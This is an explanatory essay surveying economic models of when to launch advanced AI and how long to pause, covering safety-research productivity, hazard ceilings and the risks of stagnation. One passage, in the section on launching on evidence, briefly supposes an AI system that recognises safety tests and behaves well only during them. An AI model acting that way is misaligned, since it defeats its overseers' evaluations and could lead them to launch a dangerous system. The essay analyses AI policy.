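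These models differ much less about a pause than about whether to build AI at all. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the recommended wait is at least three years in every row and seven or more in most. That includes logarithmic utility, under which Jones's planner would accept a 36 percent risk if the only alternative were never to launch. A planner who would accept that risk can still do better by waiting if the risk will be lower next year.

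Jones's planner with γ = 2 waits almost as long as someone who cares only about survival. Their values have little in common, but both lose very little by waiting.

All the waits leave out the danger from current AI systems during a pause, which Gan's model includes.

### The waits on offer in 2026

Recent proposals involve far shorter waits than most of these. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

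A delay of 126 days can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. With Bostrom's death rates and a starting risk of 20 percent, it has to lower the risk by 0.67 percentage points. If progress cut the risk by a fifth each year, the delay would lower it by about 1.5 points. With Jones's γ = 2 and a starting risk of 5 percent, a reduction of 0.03 points would be enough. The 60-day rule could therefore easily be worth having and still be much too short.

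Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which the rule would not provide. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even two extra years would be too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown to need an international agreement.

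Under these formulas, the best length of delay depends on the starting risk and how fast safety work reduces it. If the risk starts at the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent and falls by a fifth each year, a two-year delay leaves it at 48 percent. The best wait is then nine years under Bostrom's rule, using his own death rates, and 23 under Binder's. Two years would be the best wait under Bostrom's rule only if safety work removed about 88 percent of the remaining risk each year, or less than 1 percent, in which case waiting would bring little benefit. Someone who starts from a much lower risk can defend a short delay without assuming such fast progress. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year, the best wait is 2.6 years.

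These models also assume that the planner launches on the chosen date, which real governments may find difficult. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. People often give the next few minutes much more weight than later ones, and someone who does this with a dangerous launch can postpone it every time the date arrives. Repeated delays could also happen without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each group may have good personal reasons to wait a few decades, by which time a new group will have replaced it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

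## Waiting when nobody knows how fast safety improves

The launch-date formula works only if people know how dangerous AI is today and how quickly safety work will reduce the danger, and nobody knows either. This uncertainty is a separate reason to wait, because people may learn whether a technology is harmful before they commit to it.

### What information is worth

In a hypothetical example, a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it also does 40 of damage in each period, for a net loss of 30 per period. Using it for one period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and using it for both is worth 4, so the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

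Now suppose that people learn after the first period whether the technology is harmless, even if nobody has adopted it, and that nobody can give it up after adopting it. People who wait get nothing in the first period. In the second, they adopt only if the technology is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as adopting at once. The gain comes entirely from being able to reject a harmful technology, since someone who waits and then adopts regardless of what they learn gets only 2.

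The result changes if people can withdraw, or if only real use brings the harm to light.

| | Adopt at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the harm, no way back | 4 | 8 |
| Time reveals the harm, people can withdraw | 10 | 8 |
| Only use reveals the harm, no way back | 4 | 2 |
| Only use reveals the harm, people can withdraw | 10 | 2 |

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay often assumes the top row. If regulators learn mainly from real use, delay teaches them little. When people can also withdraw, it can even be right to adopt a technology that looks harmful on average, because the second period makes use of what the first one taught. In the bottom row, adopting at once is worthwhile up to a 40 percent chance of harm, compared with 25 percent if nobody learned anything. (Gans's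 January 2024 draft has a minus sign where its own algebra gives a plus, which would wrongly raise the 40 percent to 67.)

In the third row, a partial start is best. If the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible uses that go ahead, the best choice is to start with two-thirds of them, which is worth 4.7.

Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, and nobody would be left to learn from it. People can still learn from weaker systems, though, and to some extent already have. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now seems premature, because the more powerful systems built since then have done no great harm and have taught people a lot. How reassuring this is depends on whether the dangers of much stronger systems resemble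 those of today's systems.

### Faster growth and slower adoption

The standard model of the top row comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). It describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

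A sector should switch when the extra output from using the technology now exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with it. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever come. In one numerical example, that chance starts at 20 percent, and by the model's formula it falls to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best plan is therefore to adopt gradually, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

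Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth makes the technology more attractive, but it also lengthens the wait, because a sector stuck with the technology suffers damage that grows with it forever. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of that damage is 71 times its first-year level if growth is 2.6 percent, and 500 times if growth is 3.8 percent. In either case, adopting a year earlier gains only one year's extra output.

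Faster growth speeds up adoption in some sectors and delays it in others. In a calculation from their rule, the safest sectors start after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones wait 59 years instead of 43. If damage is small compared with what a sector produces, faster growth always favours faster adoption.

The paradox probably does not apply to extinction. The loss from extinction does not grow with AI's capability, whereas the damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model does. In Jones's second model, where the loss is everyone's death, faster growth makes a delay harder to justify. Acemoglu and Lensman also value every dollar equally, however rich people become, and their model requires growth to stay below the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent, it cannot handle growth of 10 or 30 percent a year. Their result fits large-scale misuse better, such as disinformation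 or AI-aided cyberattacks.

Their remedies for companies that bear only part of the damage apply more widely. A tax equal to the expected damage a company ignores would stop it from adopting too early, but the government would need a different rate for each sector. If that is impractical, the government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### Limiting companies that know more than regulators

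Companies can also learn things that a regulator cannot see. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. In their model, nobody can undo the company's decision to scale up the technology. The company and the regulator both learn from the technology's use and from the passage of time, but the company may learn more.

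The best safeguard against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company has no extra information, no other rule can do better. If the company knows more than the regulator, it may stay below the cap because it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open. Since the company worries less about harm than society does, anything that makes it hold back should make society hold back too.

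This works only if the company can slow down without penalty. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), makes a similar case for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try a technology within set limits.

Other rules can offer an equally good worst-case guarantee, but at some point the regulator would do better to change them. The adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon, so companies can expect it to last. The result still holds if slower scaling also gives people time to make the technology safer. But it doesn't determine how high the limit should be, which depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

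### A pause once the real system exists

Safety work may also speed up or slow down. Bostrom expects moderate progress at first, because researchers can study only the forerunners of the system that matters. Once that system exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, probe how it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. By then the easier problems will have been solved, so he expects progress to return to its earlier pace for several years and then become very slow.

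The launch-date rule still works if it uses the current pace of progress. The table uses invented rates of progress and Bostrom's death rates, without discounting. In it, the risk falls at an annual rate of 90 percent for three months, 50 percent for the next year and 10 percent after that.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% |
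| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% |

The pause lasts 15 months for any starting risk between 12 and 66 percent, ending when the fast progress does. So a planner who expects such a burst of progress doesn't need a precise estimate of the starting risk. The timing of the pause matters much more. A 15-month pause taken earlier, when the risk was falling by only 10 percent a year, would lower a 20 percent risk to 17.5 percent instead of 5.6 percent.

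Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the first phase. In many of his cases, it is best to speed up and then pause, because people reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where the system would normally take five years to build, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

This advice assumes that the burst of progress will happen, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on the high death rate he uses. With today's actual rate, a starting risk of 20 percent still gives a 15-month pause, but a starting risk of 50 percent gives a pause of nearly nine years if the 10 percent pace lasts that long.

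### Launching on evidence instead of a date

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it is first built. The chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so it averages 50 percent. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time.

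The average risk has fallen to 40 percent by the time of the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. These tests help identify very risky systems, but a single pass does little to distinguish a system with a 10 percent risk from one with a 20 percent risk, because the first passes 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent.

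When nobody knows how fast safety improves, the best plan is a rule for when to launch and when to keep working, given the results so far. People launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. A fixed date would make them wait too long for a safe system and not long enough for a dangerous one. In most of Bostrom's cases, the rule leads to a launch within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

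The tests raise expected welfare only slightly, partly, Bostrom says, because he assumed they would be rare and insensitive. He also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. That would be false of a system that recognised tests and behaved well only during them, and a run of passes could then lead people to launch too soon. The rule is also useless if decision-makers will launch whatever the results, like the person in the two-period example who waits and then adopts regardless.

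A flexible rule is not always much better than a fixed one. In the paper on where to get computing power for safety research, Gan considers 13 versions of safety technology. A fixed rule does almost as well as a flexible one in the ten where safety research does not also make models more capable.

### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

Before they know how productive safety research is, regulators may want to promise both that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that AI will not arrive too late. In a November 2026 paper, Gan examines when they can keep both promises.

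The model covers the dangerous period described by the AI Futures Project, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. At full speed, a company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for research on stronger AI models (capability research) and 5 percent for safety research. The period then lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. About three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when the AI models are strongest.

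The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, set at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

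Gan then constructs a policy that keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. For the first year, the company stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50. The remaining 87.5 percent goes to safety, and customers get nothing until month 30. If safety research is exactly 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't establish whether any policy would work.

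Customers lose all the value of the first two years of services but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because services grow quickly and return to their full-speed level after month 30. Customers lose less under less cautious versions. In the table, a productivity of 1 is the level the scenario assumes.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Services lost, two years | Services lost, five years | Catastrophe risk at productivity 1 |
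|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| A year of safety research, then 87.5% for safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |

Better evidence about productivity is therefore valuable. A regulator who could rule out productivity below 1 could keep both promises with less than a third of the five-year loss.

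If a ceiling has no deadline, uncertainty about how fast safety improves becomes uncertainty about how long the delay will last. Under one version of Gan's ceiling, the delay is a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that set each use's share of computing power fix the dates but leave the danger uncertain. A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. Running at the ceiling for the full 30 months would carry a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, and the policies in the table do much better only because they stay well below it most of the time.

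Unlike Bostrom's results, Gan's favor pausing early. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Lessons learned early protect every later model, and pausing is less dangerous while the models are weak. A much later start is better only if safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. Even then, starting in month 9 leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Gan's period begins after AI has automated coding. Both depend mainly on how well safety lessons from one system carry over to a stronger one.

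The main numbers in the scenario, including the 12-month deadline, are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan derives the assumed productivity of safety research from the group's guess that its safety rules would cut the risk to 40 percent, treating those rules as a 12-month pause. A lower starting risk would not change the productivity limits if the ceiling fell in proportion. But nobody knows whether the true productivity is above 0.69, so nobody can yet make the guarantee.

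### Adding a value of life and a discount rate

Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately, so the 13 percent loss assumes that no catastrophe occurs. At full speed, customers have a 25 percent chance of receiving the services that come after the dangerous period, compared with 92 percent under the policy. Weighted by those chances, five years of services are worth about three times as much under the policy. (This and the other calculations below use Gan's equations but do not appear in the paper.) In this scenario, customers should prefer the policy even if they care only about the services.

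Closer choices, such as the one between the last two policies in the table, require a value of life. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the riskier policy delivers about 88 percent of the full value of five years of services after allowing for the risk, and the safer one 85 percent. The riskier policy is better if only services count, but it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 2 percent. If a catastrophe kills everyone, then with γ = 2 and v = 6, lowering the risk from 8 to 2 percent is worth 27 percent of consumption for life, or about $10,700 a year to someone who consumes $40,000 a year. If AI services were worth $4,000 a year to that person, the safer policy would cost them about $360 a year more than the riskier one for five years.

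If a loss of control killed only one person in ten, the safer policy would still be worth about $1,400 a year for the deaths it avoided.

Gan discounts services at 3 percent a year, which makes little difference over five years. If AI made consumption grow by 30 percent a year from the start, the Ramsey rule with ρ at 1 percent and γ = 2 would give a discount rate of 61 percent. The loss under the guaranteed policy would then rise from 13 to about 36 percent of the five-year total, because the missing services come early. Pure time preference also matters because it determines the value of all the years after the fifth, which Gan's measure of services leaves out.

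## Whether standing still is safe

Jones's planner faces no risk of extinction while AI is switched off, and neither do the people in Bostrom's launch-date model. Binder's rule includes other dangers, so a planner who follows it always launches eventually. If the world is already dangerous, waiting has a downside that most of these calculations leave out. The size of that downside depends on whether the danger comes from existing technology or from inventing more.

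### Danger from time and danger from advances

Some dangers build up with time. As long as nuclear weapons exist, nuclear war could break out in any year, even if nobody invents anything. Other dangers come with each advance, such as creating a new virus or training a more capable AI, and are over if the advance turns out to be harmless.

Suppose society needs fifty years to get from today's technology to reliable defences against every threat. In the middle column of the table, today's technology carries an extinction hazard of 0.2 percent a year until then. In the last column, time itself is harmless, but ten inventions on the way each have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. (The figures are simple arithmetic.)

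| What society does | Total risk if danger builds up with time | Total risk if danger comes with each advance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its usual pace | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Goes twice as fast | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Halts for ten years on the way | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Stops for good halfway | 100% in the end | 4.9% |

Stopping for good is the worst choice in one column and the best in the other. Jones's first model belongs in the last column. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard, his planner with logarithmic utility runs it for 40 years and accepts a total risk of 33 percent. If both rates doubled, the planner would run it for 20 years and accept the same total risk.

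### Why richer societies may become safer

In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that earlier work treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

Their argument, which the December 2024 version sets out in detail, starts by assuming that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Society passes through every level, so the total danger is the sum of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress may bring dangerous levels sooner, but society spends less time at each one. The total therefore falls, provided that technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, extinction is certain at any speed.

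Stagnation also makes extinction certain, because even a small hazard adds up if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe at least once.

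To explain why technology might become safe, they let people buy safety. The most that people could consume, A, grows with technology, and they give up a share x of it through safety spending or bans on risky products. In the notation used here, the yearly hazard is

h = h̄ × A^α × (1 − x)^β,

where h̄ sets the scale. A positive α means that technology becomes more dangerous if people do nothing about it. Because β is larger than α, people who kept their consumption constant and put all the gains from growth into safety would see the hazard fall.

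At first people are too poor to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and at some point they start to pay for safety. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls towards zero. In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at about 0.18 percent in about 25 years, and then declines. Humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe in this simulation is about 65 percent, and a ten-year leap in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

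If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough, and extinction is certain in the end. Growth can then even shorten humanity's expected future. With γ at 0.71, Chetty's lower average, and the simulation's other values, the hazard would settle at about 0.29 percent a year, which gives humanity about 345 years on average. Staying at today's 0.1 percent would give it 1,000. (Both figures are calculations from the paper's formulas.)

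Safety is also expensive when γ is 1.5. By the same formulas, the share of potential consumption that people keep eventually halves every 58 years. They still get richer, but by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2. It is hard to picture governments keeping such a policy for centuries.

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) had found a similar rise and fall in risk with a different model. There, researchers choose between improving consumer goods and improving safety, and the danger comes from consumption, which is the feature Thorstad criticised. In the joint paper, technology itself is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad, but it does so only in part, because A still measures both how dangerous technology is and how much people could consume, so the model cannot represent a very dangerous technology that makes nobody richer.

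The conclusions have also become more careful. In the 2020 version, even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. The later versions add the danger that comes with each advance, which makes the case for speed much less clear.

### When speed raises the risk

For this kind of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect how dangerous each invention is, as in the last column of the table. If ζ is above 1, inventions are more dangerous when they come close together. With ζ = 2, going twice as fast doubles the danger of each invention and raises the total risk from the ten inventions from 9.6 to 18 percent.

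When both kinds of danger are present, the best speed can be finite, but it is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, according to a passage from the 2025 paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary.

The safest pace can still be slow. Suppose society in the invented example faces both dangers in the table at once, with ζ = 2. The usual pace is then almost exactly the safest. But if each invention carries a 10 percent risk at the usual pace instead of 1 percent, the safest pace is just under a third of the usual one, and slowing to it lowers the total risk from 68 to 48 percent. Stopping for good at the outset would be safer than slowing to that pace for the first 325 years, and more dangerous after that. So a planner who cares about the next ten generations might reasonably stop, while one who wants humanity to last forever would go slowly.

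Safety policy changes the conditions under which speed is harmful. Once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's values, the limit is 5, which leaves a lot of room for speed. But the limit is only 1 until the sacrifices begin, which takes another 25 years in the simulation. The higher limit also assumes that safety measures cover many inventions at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, and concede that the assumption does not fit equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Testing AI models is more like buying that equipment, since each new model needs its own tests.

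All of this assumes that governments choose the best policy. If safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances, technology can get ahead of them. In one of the paper's examples, acceleration reduces a positive chance of long-term survival to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down lowers the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

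Such a failure is easy to imagine. One objection, from a forum post about an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries develop dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. Greater wealth would not remove that fear. A government that thinks it is in a race may keep spending on more capable weapons or AI long after its citizens would rather spend the money on safety.

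Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

### A year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) estimates what would happen if all science stopped for one year. He considers the danger that small groups may become able to engineer deadly viruses, perhaps around 2038, which would raise everyone's yearly risk of death. Stopping science for a year would delay this danger by a year, but people would also lose a year's worth of discoveries.

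In a simplified version, a parent weighs the effects on a child and a grandchild. A year of science exposes both to one more year of danger. Discoveries take so long to spread that only the grandchild benefits, with an income 0.25 percent higher and a life 0.26 percent longer. Clancy uses logarithmic utility and values a year of life at 2 years of consumption, so the extra income adds about 0.13 percent to lifetime utility. The gains total 0.39 percent for one person, but the danger affects two, so science is worthwhile if the danger adds less than about 0.19 percent a year to the death rate.

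Clancy's preferred model gives a break-even of 0.12 percent. The value of a year of life matters less here than in Jones's models, because most of the benefit is longer life. Raising v from 2 to 6 lowers the simplified break-even only from 0.19 to 0.15 percent.

Clancy estimates the actual danger from a forecasting tournament. Up to 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 biosecurity experts answered the relevant questions after debating them. The table shows the yearly increases in risk that he derives from their answers.

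| Increase once the dangerous period begins | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death from an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of human extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Even the experts' figure for deaths is less than a third of the 0.12 percent break-even point. If engineered viruses could kill many people but never end civilisation, science would clearly be worth continuing. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

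The possibility of extinction can reverse this. With the experts' forecasts, one version of the model favours the pause if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is more than a hundred times lower, so by simple scaling the future would have to be worth over 10,000 such years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. There were only 14 experts, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so there is little basis for choosing between the two groups.

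Clancy's pause cannot prevent the dangerous period, because the same discoveries come a year later. Whether it even shortens the period depends on what brings the danger to an end. Suppose that, without a pause, the period would last fifty years, from 2038 to 2088:

- If something unaffected by the pause ends it in 2088, a pause before 2038 shortens it to 49 years.
- If science ends it by producing better defences, a pause before 2038 moves both dates and leaves it at 50 years.
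- If science ends it but the pause comes after 2038, the period lasts 51 years.

Clancy raises the possibility that AI will advance separately from academic science and produce the defences. In that case, faster progress in biology would give terrorists new weapons before anyone could defend against those weapons.

### Pausing AI alone

Clancy leaves out the dangers of AI itself because companies outside academic science drive AI progress. But the dates matter in the same way for a pause in frontier AI. The danger would end mainly through safety research, which can continue while companies stop making models more capable. Such a pause can shorten the dangerous period or make it safer, whereas stopping all science would also stop the work on defences.

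Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, so it does not settle whether to pause AI alone. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may lower the risk more than changing the speed of all technology. 2PM ignores this distinction and treats their paper as a case against pauses in general.

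The 2026 proposals are also far from permanent stagnation. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

Separating safe from dangerous research may be difficult. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought any such separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

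Much of the danger from frontier AI seems to come with each advance, because nobody knows how a more capable system will behave until it exists. But a model that has escaped control, or that criminals have copied, stays dangerous for as long as it is in use. Gan assumes the two kinds of danger are equal when development runs at full speed. Even so, a year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard and removes 0.89 from the hazard that follows.

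A pause also prolongs any other dangers that advanced AI would have removed. From Ord's estimates, Clancy derives a 1-in-15 chance of extinction from causes other than AI by 2100, or about 0.08 percent a year. Suppose a successful launch would end all of these dangers at once. For Jones's planner with γ = 2 and a starting AI risk of 5 percent, a one-year pause would then have to lower the AI risk by 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.10. (This is a calculation from Jones's formulas.)

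The extra 0.07 points are probably an overestimate. Part of the 0.08 percent comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet, and AI may help people build them, so a pause in AI could delay some of these dangers too. Clancy cites a 2023 experiment in which language models acted as tutors for developing biological weapons, though critics noted that it didn't compare them with an ordinary web search. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, commenters ask whether the hazard would drop almost to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new ways to destroy the world. Their argument suggests that today's technology accounts for only part of the danger, although the hazard wouldn't fall that far because nuclear weapons already exist.

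If the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.08 percent a year, it adds up to 0.16 percent over a two-year pause and about 4 percent over a fifty-year pause. This risk is therefore a serious objection to an indefinite pause, but a weak one to a pause of a year or two that makes AI noticeably safer.
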